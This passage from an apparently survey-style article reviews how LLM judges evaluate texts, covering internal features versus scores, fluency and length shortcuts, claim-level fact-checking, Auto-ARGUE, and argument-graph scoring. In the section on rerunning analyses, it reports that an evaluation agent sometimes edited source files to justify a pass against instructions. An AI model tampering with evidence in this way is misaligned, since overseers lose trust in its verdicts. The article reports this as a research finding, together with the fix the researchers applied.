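where $X$ is a measure of the judge's output, such as its expected rating. A value of 1 means that the replacement fully restored the clean result, and 0 means that it did nothing.

In both judges, the first few of the 32 layers detected the change at the altered word. Middle layers compared it with the context and passed the result to the end of the prompt, and later layers turned that result into a rating. Themis's final rating was 2 out of 5 for wrong names and negations and 4 for wrong tenses. It penalised errors of fact more than errors of grammar, so it probably responds to more than surface polish.

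Vasava and Jiang kept only the summaries whose rating changed when they inserted the error. Their experiment therefore shows how an error changes the rating, but it can't show where the process fails when the rating stays the same.

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, looked for the information that gets lost. Their November study had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters, score 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Experts had already rated the same summaries. The method has four steps:

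1. Record the judge's internal state at the last word of the prompt, just before it gives a score.
2. Break that state down into simpler features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents it as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero.
3. Keep the features that are active disproportionately often on summaries the experts rated well, or on those they rated badly. This left 42 to 87 features per criterion.
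4. Fit a simple regression that predicts the experts' ratings from these features on 1,280 summaries, then test it on the other 320.

The regression is trained on expert ratings and the judge isn't, so the regression might do better only because it has learned how the experts use the scale. Haldar and colleagues therefore fitted a second regression to the probabilities the judge assigned to the five possible scores. The table shows agreement with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance and negative values mean systematic disagreement.

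| Criterion | Gemma: score | Gemma: refitted output | Gemma: internal features | Qwen: score | Qwen: refitted output | Qwen: internal features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Factual consistency | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.38 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

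The internal features beat the judge's score in seven of the eight comparisons, although the margins for relevance are small enough to be chance. A separate regression on 13 surface properties of the summaries, including length and punctuation, reached at most 0.14, so the features capture more than those simple cues.

The largest gap between the experts and the judges was on fluency, and it comes mostly from how the two groups used the rating scale. The experts gave 86% of the summaries a 5 for fluency. The judges scored them much lower, perhaps because the rubric penalised capitalisation errors and the summaries were all in lower case. Refitting the judges' output closes 82% of the gap for Gemma and 71% for Qwen. Because these judges were too harsh on the prose, the gap does not show that fluent writing won them over.

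Factual consistency, meaning agreement with the article, is the criterion closest to rigour, and its results differ between the two judges. Qwen's internal features predicted the experts' ratings considerably better than its score did, but Gemma's score predicted them better than its features did. No criterion covered the validity of an argument. The evidence is also correlational, and a model can hold information that it never uses. So the study shows that a judge's score can omit information that its internal features contain, but not that judges internally detect the reasoning errors that their scores don't penalise.

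The study does count against the idea that judges form only one overall impression of a text. Haldar and colleagues selected features separately on two halves of the data. The two sets overlapped by 86% in Gemma and 83% in Qwen when the criterion was the same, and by 62% and 40% when the criteria differed. However, each prompt asked about a single criterion, so the separation might not hold when one prompt asks about all of them.

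### From a stated concern to a number

A judge's score can also fail to reflect its own comments. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *BadScientist* that AI reviewers that raised concerns about a paper's integrity often still scored it high enough for acceptance. These reviewers had noticed a possible problem, so neither missing information nor poor detection explains their scores.

Part of the problem may be how LLM judges weigh errors. Mao and colleagues examined 64 exam answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's mark was at least two points off. In 26 of them, the main reason was that the model misjudged how serious an error was, often by giving partial credit for reasoning the student hadn't supplied. In another 20, the model was too lenient about a gap in the logic, such as a missing condition. Mao and colleagues conclude that the model accepts roughly correct work where the markers want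 a complete argument.

A single score also conveys little detail. A five-point scale can carry at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits of information per text, and only if the judge uses all five scores equally often. In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the judge gave 192 of 298 responses a 5, and its scores carried 1.56 bits.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found the same crowding at the top of the scale. Two of its judges gave even the worse answer in each pair an average score between 7 and 8 out of 10. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the better answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and InternLM2.5 20B in 16.9%. These rates were low largely because many pairs tied. When a judge rated the same text repeatedly, at least one rating in five differed from its most common score for that text. When most texts get nearly the same score, even a small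 effect of style can change their order.

### Learned shortcuts

According to the shortcut explanation, the better texts in the training data also tend to be more fluent, longer or better organised, and these properties are easier to detect than a valid argument. Training rewards correct predictions however the model reaches them, so the model comes to rely on these properties. It then fails on weak arguments that have them and strong arguments that lack them.

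A small calculation shows that even an ideal judge would do this. Put rigour $r$ and fluency $f$ on standard scales with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\rho$ be their correlation in the texts the judge learned from. Suppose that the judge can't observe rigour directly and gets only an imperfect reading $\hat r$, with error variance $\sigma^2$. If everything follows a normal distribution, its best estimate of rigour is

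$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid f, \hat r] = (1-k)\,\rho f + k\,\hat r, \qquad k = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1-\rho^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the correlation between fluency and argument quality is 0.6. If the judge reads arguments fairly well, with an error variance of $\sigma^2 = 0.64$, the weight on fluency is 0.3 and the weight on its reading of the argument is 0.5. If it reads them badly, with $\sigma^2 = 5.76$, the weights become 0.54 and 0.1. If it reads them perfectly, the weight on fluency is zero.

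In this calculation, hiding the source also makes the judge's estimate of rigour noisier, so its best guess depends more on the prose. Such a judge does as well as it can on texts like those it learned from, but it goes wrong when a counterfactual edit breaks the usual link between fluency and rigour. It may also go wrong on text by language models, which tends to be fluent whether or not the content is sound. It is unclear how closely real judges resemble this ideal one.

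### What researchers have observed directly

Most of the direct evidence comes from reward models. A reward model learns from people's choices between answers to predict which one they would prefer, and developers use its predictions to train chat models. These chat models often serve as LLM judges.

Surface cues weakly predict people's choices. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects earlier findings that preferred answers tend to be longer. In one of them, picking the longer answer matched 57.1% of human choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chat models, against 50% for guessing. Training with a reward model can greatly amplify a slight preference like this.

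Surface features such as length can be signs of either a chosen or a rejected answer. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for simple patterns that separate the two in RewardBench 2, a collection of test questions for reward models. In one of the benchmark's six parts, length and heavy formatting were signs of a rejected answer. Because RewardBench 2 is a test set, this result shows which cues a model could use, but not which ones it has learned.

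*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and LLM judges on pairs of answers in which one version exaggerated a single feature. The models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. When one version was vaguer or had more jargon, the models' preferences differed from people's in more than half of the pairs. The study also found that such features were unevenly distributed between chosen and rejected answers in widely used training data.

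The same study then retrained reward models on pairs designed to break the link. If the bias came from the data, changing the data should reduce it, and it did. The average mismatch with human preferences fell by 6.9%, and the gap between the models' leanings and people's fell by 10.6%. This is the closest thing to causal evidence for the shortcut explanation. The reductions are modest, so either the new data were too weak to remove the bias or much of it comes from elsewhere.

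Length bias has persisted despite attempts to remove it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined reward models already trained against length bias and found that reward still correlated with length, at 0.37 in one model and 0.27 in another. A correction developed on other data raised the first model's correlation to 0.44. Some of this correlation may be justified, because longer answers can be better.

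Removing a cue completely can also do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which two methods of reducing the influence of length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on questions where people wanted the longer answer. Length carries some information about quality, which is why a model would learn to use it.

### Where the evidence runs out

These studies show that models learn preferences for length and layout from human choices. Extending this conclusion to polished but invalid arguments requires two assumptions that nobody has tested directly. The first is that models learn to reward fluent reasoning the same way they learn to reward bullet points. The second is that they miss errors because of this learned preference, rather than simply because the argument is hard to follow.

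The first step is plausible, since coherence mattered far more than factuality in the human preferences that Jahan and colleagues analysed. But their analysis doesn't show what any judge learned from such preferences.

Mao and colleagues partly tested whether style causes a judge's errors. They took 72 exam answers that Gemini 3 Pro had marked at least two points wrong and rewrote them in a tidy, standard format while preserving the students' logic. After the rewriting, 89% of the marks were still at least two points off. The other 11% may have improved for reasons unrelated to style, because the researchers had chosen answers with bad marks, and marking the original text again would probably have corrected a few. The test shows that clumsy presentation wasn't the main reason for the wrong marks, but it doesn't show how a judge responds to a bad argument that is well presented.

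Unfamiliar reasoning may have mattered more. On the same problems, Gemini 3 Pro's scores were off by at least two points for 13% of the language models' solutions and 29% of the students'. The steps in the students' mistakes were also harder for a small language model to predict than the steps in machine-written mistakes, and rewriting the students' steps in a standard style did not make them more predictable.

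## Checking claims against retrieved sources

A judge finds far more external errors when it can see the source, but a research report may draw on hundreds of documents that nobody has gathered for the judge. Claim decomposition makes the problem manageable by splitting the report into short statements. A system then looks for evidence on each statement, checks it without the surrounding prose, and counts how many statements the evidence supports.

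### The six steps

The bus company's brake-pad trial shows how the procedure works:

1. Split the text into claims. A language model turns the sentence about drawing lots into three: the company has 100 buses, it drew lots to pick 50 of them, and it fitted those 50 with a new pad.
2. Make each claim understandable alone. "The pads had worn out on 8 of those buses" becomes "Within a year, the new pads had worn out on 8 of the 50 refitted buses."
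3. Select the claims that evidence could confirm or refute. A remark such as "good brakes are a comfort to passengers" drops out.
4. Retrieve evidence for each claim from a fixed collection, an encyclopaedia or a web search. Here it would be the maintenance log.
5. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided. If the log lists 18 refitted buses with worn pads, it contradicts the claim of 8.
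6. Aggregate the labels into a score.

The model that splits a text into claims has to preserve the text's errors. *FactReasoner* (2025) prompts the model to replace pronouns with names, add nothing and leave false information unchanged. If the model corrected a wrong figure, the checker would miss the error.

How small a claim should be is less clear. Schmidt and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, describe an atomic fact as the smallest self-contained statement of one relation or attribute, but leave open what counts as one. Another splitter might find five claims in the sentence about drawing lots. Since the score is usually the share of claims that the sources support, it depends partly on how finely the splitter divides the text.

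### From biographies to research reports

Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 to check machine-written biographies against Wikipedia. According to Schmidt and Dennig, the method was inspired by an older way of evaluating summaries that compares small pieces of content. In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, which uses web searches instead of a fixed source. A language model writes search queries for each fact and judges the results.

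*ElementCheck* (2026) describes what several successors changed. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence can settle, because long answers mix facts with advice and opinion. VeriFastScore trained Llama-3.1-8B to extract and verify all the claims in roughly one pass. FaStFact skips some searches based on the model's confidence, and gathers longer passages from each document than the snippets search engines return. Skipping searches saves money, but it makes the check rely partly on the model's memory again, so a confident misconception could pass unchecked.

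Research reports are harder to check than biographies. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeepFact* that many evaluations only check whether each cited source supports its sentence. This approach skips uncited claims, which often combine information from several documents. It also accepts claims whose sources are outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

The verifier DeepFact-Eval uses the whole report as context for each claim, plans several searches, and summarises the documents it finds. It then generates follow-up questions about details missing from the summaries, and either searches again or gives a verdict with reasons. On its developers' benchmark of research-report claims, it was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE and 14.3 points more accurate than GPTResearcher, a general research agent that they adapted for checking claims.

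These comparisons depend on accurate labels, and people find such claims hard to label. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists and let each one choose the reports they felt most confident about. The researchers mixed in some claims whose correct labels they already knew, without telling the specialists which ones. The faulty claims in this hidden set contained realistic errors, such as reversed cause and effect, a dropped qualifier or a citation to the wrong work.

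Without help, the specialists labelled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four-fifths of those claims were faulty, so labelling every claim faulty would have been correct about 80% of the time. The specialists must have caught between 51% and 76% of the faulty claims, depending on how many of the sound ones they labelled correctly.

The specialists did much better as referees. In this second arrangement, an AI agent that disagreed with an existing label had to submit evidence, and the specialist decided whose reasons were stronger. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, specialists and agents together labelled 90.9% of the hidden claims correctly, leaving about one in eleven wrong. This process may also favour DeepFact-Eval in the comparison with SAFE, because verifiers can propose changes to the labels that later determine their scores.

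### What the precision score counts

The usual summary of all this work is precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}.$$

Suppose a report on the brake pads makes 40 claims. Thirty-six describe the fleet, the supplier and the trial, and the evidence supports them all. The other four are false claims that the pads halved the company's accident rate, and the report's recommendation depends on them. Precision is 36/40 = 0.90, the same as for a sound report with four wrong dates.

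Precision here is the share of a report's claims that the retrieved sources support, whereas in earlier sections it meant the share of a judge's flags that were correct. A checker could label all 40 claims correctly and still give the unsound report a precision of 0.90.

Splitting claims into sub-claims makes this dilution worse. In the dataset of *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), 20.3% of whole claims were false, but only 8.3% of the sub-claims were. One false part can make a whole claim false, but after splitting, the claim's true parts raise the text's score. Trivial statements raise it too. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives the example "2025 is a date". If a splitter extracted 40 more statements like this from the brake-pad report, the report's precision would rise to 0.95.

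An evaluator can reduce the dilution by weighting claims by their importance. If the four accident claims count five times as much as the others, the score falls from 0.90 to 36/56 = 0.64. But a judge that misunderstands the argument may choose the weights badly. Huang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by labelling whole sentences and failing any sentence that has a bad part. The sound parts of a sentence then can't offset a false one, but a false conclusion still counts as only one sentence among many.

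### Measuring what a text leaves out

A text can reach perfect precision by making only one true claim. Evaluators therefore also measure recall, the share of the facts a text should include that appear in it. Deciding which facts a text should include is difficult.

SAFE's developers scored an answer's completeness by dividing its number of supported claims by a target, the median number of claims that a group of models produced. If that median were 60, a complete answer with 40 supported claims would score only 0.67. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) object in *Beyond Precision* that the number of facts a good answer needs depends on the question, so the number models typically produce is a poor guide.

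Their alternative retrieves documents about the question and extracts a list of reference facts. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The two ratings combine into an importance score, $\text{imp}(f)$, and then

$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_{f \text{ covered}} \text{imp}(f)}{\sum_f \text{imp}(f)},$$

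where the lower sum runs over every fact on the list.

Jafari and colleagues tested six smaller or older models and concluded that they generally had higher precision than recall, though the gap varied by task. On a set of varied writing requests, 33.4% of GPT-4o-mini's claims had support (precision), and its answers covered 7.2% of the reference facts (recall). On a set of factual questions, where web searches supplied the evidence, its recall (42.6%) was higher than its precision (38.6%). The models covered important facts more reliably than minor ones.

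Leaving out even a few qualifications can mislead readers. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) studied groups of models that discussed facts from a news article, and found that losing caveats, counterevidence or conditions could make the remaining facts misleading even when a fair amount of the content survived. In the brake-pad report, omitting the one sentence that says nobody recorded accidents would mislead a reader who cares about safety, even if every statement about wear were true.

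A recall check could in principle catch the deletions that every reviewer missed in Litvak's test, such as the removed statement about preregistration. To catch that one, its reference list would need an entry for preregistration. A list of facts extracted from documents on the same subject might well lack one, because preregistration concerns how the researchers worked rather than what they found.

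### Auto-ARGUE and reports with citations

*On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024) introduced ARGUE, the framework behind the most developed system for judging reports with citations. Walden, Mason and colleagues (2025) automated it in *Auto-ARGUE*. The system takes as input the report, the request behind it, the document collection and a set of "nuggets". A nugget is a question that a good report should answer, paired with acceptable answers and the documents that support them.

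An LLM judge then goes through the report sentence by sentence and answers yes-or-no questions:

- If the sentence has citations, does each cited document support it?
- If it has none, does it need one? As *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) explains, a sentence that repeats an earlier statement does not.
- Does the sentence correctly answer any nugget question? A report can also earn credit by correctly stating that the collection doesn't contain the answer.

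Sentence precision is the share of a report's sentences that are supported by all their citations. Nugget recall is the share of nuggets that the report answers correctly. A weighted version counts "vital" nuggets as 1 and "okay" ones as 0.5, so a report that answers six of eight vital nuggets and two of four okay ones has a weighted recall of (6 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.70.

Walden and colleagues compared Auto-ARGUE's rankings of 51 report-writing system runs with human rankings and found good agreement, especially on sentence precision. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger test at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. Teams submitted reports based on news stories in four languages, and human assessors scored the short ones, which were limited to 2,000 characters. Auto-ARGUE scored the same reports, using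 a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as its judge.

Kendall's tau ($\tau$) measures how well two rankings match. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so if there are no ties, the rankings agree on a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs. The gap-aware version in the table penalises swaps less when the scores are close.

| Measure | Kendall's tau with human ranking | Pairs in the same order | Gap-aware tau |
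|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences supported by their citations | 0.663 | 83% | 0.521 |
| Nuggets covered | 0.549 | 77% | 0.417 |
| Both combined | 0.622 | 81% | 0.496 |

Auto-ARGUE therefore put about one in five pairs of systems in the wrong order. The gap-aware figures were lower than the ordinary ones, so some of these pairs were systems that the assessors had scored quite differently. If the mistakes had mostly involved near-ties, the gap-aware figures would have been higher.

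Auto-ARGUE's scores were far too high. It gave the system that human assessors scored highest overall a combined score of 0.562, compared with the assessors' 0.145. It also put that system's coverage of the nuggets at 50%, compared with the assessors' 23%. A developer could use Auto-ARGUE to choose between two systems, but shouldn't treat its score as a measure of how good a report is.

The human scores are also incomplete. Because of an assignment error, people judged only 17,071 of the 25,032 pairs of sentences and cited documents, and GPT-5 Mini judged the rest. On 1,000 pairs that people had judged, its precision and recall were both about 0.81, so nearly a fifth of its positive judgments were wrong. Lawrie and colleagues note that these figures are similar to the agreement the organisers reached when they rechecked a small sample by hand.

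Citation support isn't enough to judge a report by, because a report can score well on it and still tell the reader almost nothing they asked for. In Auto-ARGUE's evaluation of one entry, citations supported 97% of the sentences, but the entry covered less than 1% of the nuggets, the pieces of information the reader wanted. Human assessors gave the same entry 48% for support and zero for coverage.

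A related contest asked teams to build automatic judges for the RAGTIME reports. Students at the University of New Hampshire entered several, and *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, by Tran, McCarthy and colleagues, describes the results. The organisers' Auto-ARGUE reached a tau of 0.636 with the human ranking. The best competing entry reached 0.559 with a small entailment model that only checked each cited sentence against its first usable citation. Ranking reports by length gave 0.222.

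On individual topics, that simple checker's correlation with human scores was only 0.168, compared with 0.607 for Auto-ARGUE. It may be good enough to rank systems over many reports, but it is unreliable for judging a single report.

On their development data, the New Hampshire students also tried a judge that was given only the request and the report. GPT-4o-mini wrote a five-item checklist for each topic and marked each report against it. Its ranking agreed well with a ranking by nugget coverage (0.669) but had almost no relation to a ranking by citation support (−0.048). Auto-ARGUE helped produce those reference rankings, so they are not an independent standard. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from a judge that can check which topics a report mentions but not whether its sources support it.

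Auto-ARGUE still relies on people to write the nuggets, an average of 16 for each request at TREC. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) points out that such evaluation is only partly automatic, and proposes a way to generate nuggets by machine. This would save labour, but a model that can't identify what matters in a field may write the wrong questions. Human assessment of longer reports, of up to 10,000 characters, would have cost too much, so only Auto-ARGUE scored them, and nobody knows how well it agrees with people on reports of that length.

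### Marking answers without an answer key

When a question has one right answer, the evidence can be as simple as an answer key. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, a study of three languages, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (July 2026) found that judges tended to give credit for wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding the reference to the prompt reversed as many as 85% of the right-or-wrong verdicts in the most extreme case. The changes generally moved the verdicts closer to a sample of human labels.

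*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) reports the same weakness in a technical field. Six systems each answered 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, and only 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were right. Without the answer key, two open-weight judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters could not tell right answers from wrong ones.

A lenient judge greatly overstates accuracy when most answers are wrong. For example, on a set where only 20% of answers are right, a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones would report an accuracy of 66%, more than three times the true figure.

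Judges show a similar bias when they check feedback on programs. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models on feedback about 366 buggy Python programs. The models accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but were poor at rejecting incorrect feedback. Models that ranked highly as chat assistants were not reliably better at this.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) offers a simple model of how a judge works without a key. It solves the problem itself and accepts the candidate's answer only if the two match. Let $c$ be the probability that the judge's own answer is right and $k$ the number of possible answers, and assume that its mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones. Then

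$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) = c, \qquad P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{1-c}{k-1}.$$

With $c = 0.7$ and four options, the judge accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Its main error is rejecting right answers, whereas the judges in these experiments accepted too many wrong ones. Real judges must therefore violate one of the assumptions. They may make the same mistakes as the models they judge, or they may read the candidate's answer and accept it instead of solving the problem, as GPT-4 did with the fruit-price puzzle.

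As Kumar and colleagues also found, a reference answer works best when there is only one right answer. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), the small judge Kev-4B, when given a reference answer, reached 88.0% accuracy on JudgeBench, where each item has a correct answer. On tasks that required following precise instructions, where many responses could be acceptable, its accuracy was 28% with a reference answer and 50% with a checklist.

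### Rerunning the analysis

A paper's account of an experiment can be fluent, consistent and well cited even if the experiment doesn't work. If the code and data are available, an evaluator can run the code and check the paper's claims against the results. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for research on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

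The system, MechEvalAgent, runs on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and fills in yes-or-no checklists on three questions:

- Do the reported results support the claims, and does the code do what the plan describes?
- Does the code run, and does an independent rerun give the same results?
- Do the findings hold for a new model or new data?

The agent that repeats the experiment can't see the original report, so it can't copy the expected numbers. A separate agent then compares the two sets of results.

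Bai and colleagues tested the system on 30 projects: ten AI replications of known studies, ten AI investigations of open questions and ten repositories by human researchers. It agreed with human experts on more than 80% of checklist verdicts in each area. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the system had no code, or could read the code but not run it. Some disagreement was inevitable in these conditions, because the experts had rerun the code. Both restricted versions marked too many items as failed, much as Kumar and colleagues' judges did when they had no source.

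Some of the errors would be hard to find by reading. One AI-written report gave a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun produced 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. Another report concluded that its results "strongly" supported a hypothesis, although the code showed that the proposed mechanism had retained −4.2% of the model's performance. If the hypothesis had been right, the mechanism should have retained most of that performance.

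The system caught 67 of the 87 failures that the human experts found. It also reported 51 that the experts had not listed, though some of these reflect different readings of the checklist, such as whether repeated code counts as a fault, rather than errors the experts overlooked. Three of the paper's own authors did the human evaluation, with one assigned to each project. They averaged 2.2 hours per project, while the system usually took less than half an hour on the AI-written ones.

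A judge that can run code can also interfere with the evidence. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, though it had been instructed not to. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files and monitored them for changes.

A successful rerun confirms that the code produces the reported number. Judging whether that number supports the paper's conclusion still requires reasoning, because a flawed experiment can give the same misleading result every time.

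### How errors get through

#### Bad splitting

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) sets out requirements for splitting a sentence into claims. Each claim must match the sentence's meaning and include the context it needs, and the claims together must cover the whole sentence without repeating one another. For example, "The drug lowers blood pressure" fails if the original sentence limited the effect to people over 60, because the checker would then look for evidence of a claim that isn't in the text.

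Current models rarely distort simple factual texts when splitting them into claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers examined 410 claims from 15 responses. Only one claim misstated the response, and 13 others (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding text. The responses were factual answers about people, science and geography. An argument full of conditions and exceptions would probably be harder to split.

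People don't always agree on what makes a good split. Three annotators rated splits for *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* on five qualities, including clarity and completeness, and all three gave the same verdict in 74% to 93% of cases, depending on the quality.

Splitting a claim into sub-claims can make the final verdict worse, even when the split is good. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* found that splitting helped when each sub-claim had its own matching evidence and a reliable label. Splitting could make no difference or do harm when evidence was gathered only for the whole claim or when the labels were noisy. Errors also accumulate across sub-claims. A checker that labels each of five sub-claims correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets all five right only 59% of the time.

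#### Missing evidence

A claim can lack support because it is false or because the search missed the right page. In Jafari and colleagues' test, most claims were labeled "not supported", and far fewer contradicted the evidence. The best model's biographies had a precision of only 14.1%. The models made about three claims for every reference fact in the biographies, so many of their true claims may have had no reference fact to match.

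The 14.1% figure combines the model's errors with gaps in retrieval, which the study doesn't separate, so it shouldn't be read as the share of biographical claims that are true. A fluent text that keeps to well-documented facts would score better than an equally accurate one about an obscure person.

#### Unreliable evidence

A judge may follow the evidence it is given even when that evidence is wrong. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested this on the values that AI agents pass to software tools, such as the date in a booking request. The experiment replaced the correct value in each reference text with a wrong one and left the rest unchanged. On two of the three benchmarks, all four judges then accepted fewer of the correct values, by 15 to 57 percentage points, and more of the wrong ones, by 20 to 58 points.

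The judges still had the material needed to work out the right value. Some had accepted correct values before they received any reference, then rejected them after reading the altered one. A judge that relies this heavily on its evidence will repeat the errors in a retracted paper or a carelessly written web page. Searching several sources, as DeepFact-Eval does, should reduce this risk, though less so when the sources have copied from one another.

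#### New claims

If the bus company is the first to test its brake pad, a web search will find nothing about the result, and the checker will correctly label it undecided. The checker would give the same label to the made-up experiment that a rewriting model added to one of Baumann and colleagues' papers.

The evaluator then has to decide how to count these undecided claims. In a paper with 30 supported claims and 10 undecided ones, precision is 0.75 if the undecided claims count against it, and 1.00 if they don't count at all. Counting them penalises original research, but leaving them out means a paper can include invented claims without lowering its score. Readers therefore need the number of undecided claims as well as the score. Rerunning the analysis can separate some real results from invented ones, but only when the researchers have shared their code and data. None of the accuracy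 figures for these checkers are reported separately for new claims, so the size of this problem is unknown.

#### True statements, invalid argument

An argument might read: "The new pads lasted longer in the trial. Therefore, they make buses safer. The company should fit them to every bus." If a separate crash study has shown that the pads do make buses safer, a claim checker finds support for the first two sentences and drops the third because it is a recommendation, which gives a precision of 1.00.

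Yet the argument is invalid, because durability alone doesn't establish safety. The error is in the inference marked by "therefore", a word the splitter removed when it divided the text into separate claims. Better search or more accurate labeling wouldn't reveal the error, since both claims are already labeled correctly.

Some checkers catch errors of inference when the whole inference is in a single sentence. Huang and colleagues included reversed causes and excessive generalisations among their hidden claims, but they report one accuracy figure for all types of error. When the premises and the conclusion are pages apart, a checker has to record which claims are supposed to support which, and test those links as well as the claims.

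## Mapping the argument before judging it

A claim checker misses the bad inference in the brake-pad argument because it separates the claims and drops the word "therefore". Argument mining keeps the connections between statements by finding a text's claims and premises, then labeling which statements support or attack which others. The result is an argument graph, with a node for each statement and an arrow for each relation.

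Caputo, Greco and La Cava, in *ARGUS*, divide the work into four steps, and their tool uses a language model for all of them:

1. Segmentation marks the stretches of text that form part of an argument.
2. Classification labels each stretch, for instance as a claim or a premise.
3. Relation identification finds the pairs that are connected.
4. Relation classification labels each connection as support or attack.

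A conventional logic program then works out which arguments can stand together.

In the unsound version of the bus paragraph, the counts of worn pads support the claim that the new pad lasts longer. The author treats that claim as support for another, that the pad makes buses safer. The admission that nobody recorded accidents attacks the safety claim.

The fluent and clumsy versions of the paragraph should produce the same graph, so a program that computes its verdict from the graph can't reward the better prose. People can also trace the verdict back to particular links. *ARGORA* (2026) makes this point about debates between several models, where a judge usually reads the transcript and picks a winner. According to the paper, it is then hard to tell which reasoning produced the outcome.

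Mapping the argument first can separate rigour from fluency only if the graph matches the text, models judge single links more soundly than whole texts, and arguments that look strong in the graph are sound more often than those that look weak.

### How weights move through a graph

*Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2026) uses a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework. "Bipolar" means the graph contains both support and attack. "Quantitative" means each statement starts with a weight between 0 and 1, called its base score. Supporting statements raise this weight and attacking statements lower it.

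Their update rule, DF-QuAD, first combines the strengths of a statement's supporters into one number, $v_s$, and those of its attackers into another, $v_a$. Both use the same formula:

$$F(v_1, \dots, v_n) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - v_i),$$

with $F = 0$ if there are none. The statement's base score $v_0$ then moves up or down:

$$\text{strength} = \begin{cases} v_0 + (1 - v_0)(v_s - v_a) & \text{if } v_s \ge v_a, \\ v_0 - v_0\,(v_a - v_s) & \text{if } v_a > v_s. \end{cases}$$

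The program starts with the outermost statements, which have no supporters or attackers, and works inward to the conclusion.

Suppose the bus company concludes that the new pads make its buses safer, and this conclusion has a base score of 0.5. The main support is that longer-lasting pads cause fewer brake failures (0.8). A weaker support is that drivers say the brakes feel better (0.2). Together they give $v_s = 1 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.84$, which raises the conclusion's score to $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.84 = 0.92$.

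Now someone objects that mechanics replace worn pads at inspection, before they can cause a failure (0.9). This undercuts the main support, whose strength falls to $0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.08$. The combined support falls to $1 - 0.92 \times 0.8 = 0.264$, and the conclusion to 0.63.

| Graph | Main support | Weaker support | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports only | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| With the objection to the main support | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
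| With a direct attack on the conclusion as well (0.6) | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The conclusion has lost its main support but is still above its starting weight of 0.5, so a system that accepts anything above 0.5 would still accept the company's conclusion after the objection. Removing every support would only return it to 0.5. Lowering it further would take a direct attack on the conclusion, such as evidence that accidents did not fall after the refit.

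The result also depends on the base scores. If a model gave the objection 0.3 instead of 0.9, the conclusion would fall only to 0.82. A model that assigns these scores reads the wording of each statement, so confident prose can influence the verdict through them, even though the program that combines the scores doesn't process the text.

A larger difficulty is that authors seldom write down the objections to their own mistakes, so a graph extracted from a fluent, one-sided paper may consist almost entirely of supports. The judge then has to notice the flaw on its own and add the missing attack.

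### Forecasts from argument graphs

Gorur and colleagues had models write one argument for and one against each claim about a future event, to decide whether the claim would come true. In a deeper version, the models also wrote one argument supporting and one attacking each of those arguments. The data were 2,923 question-answer pairs from the forecasting site Good Judgment Open and 388 questions from Metaculus. Some runs also included summaries of relevant articles from the *New York Times* or the *Guardian*.

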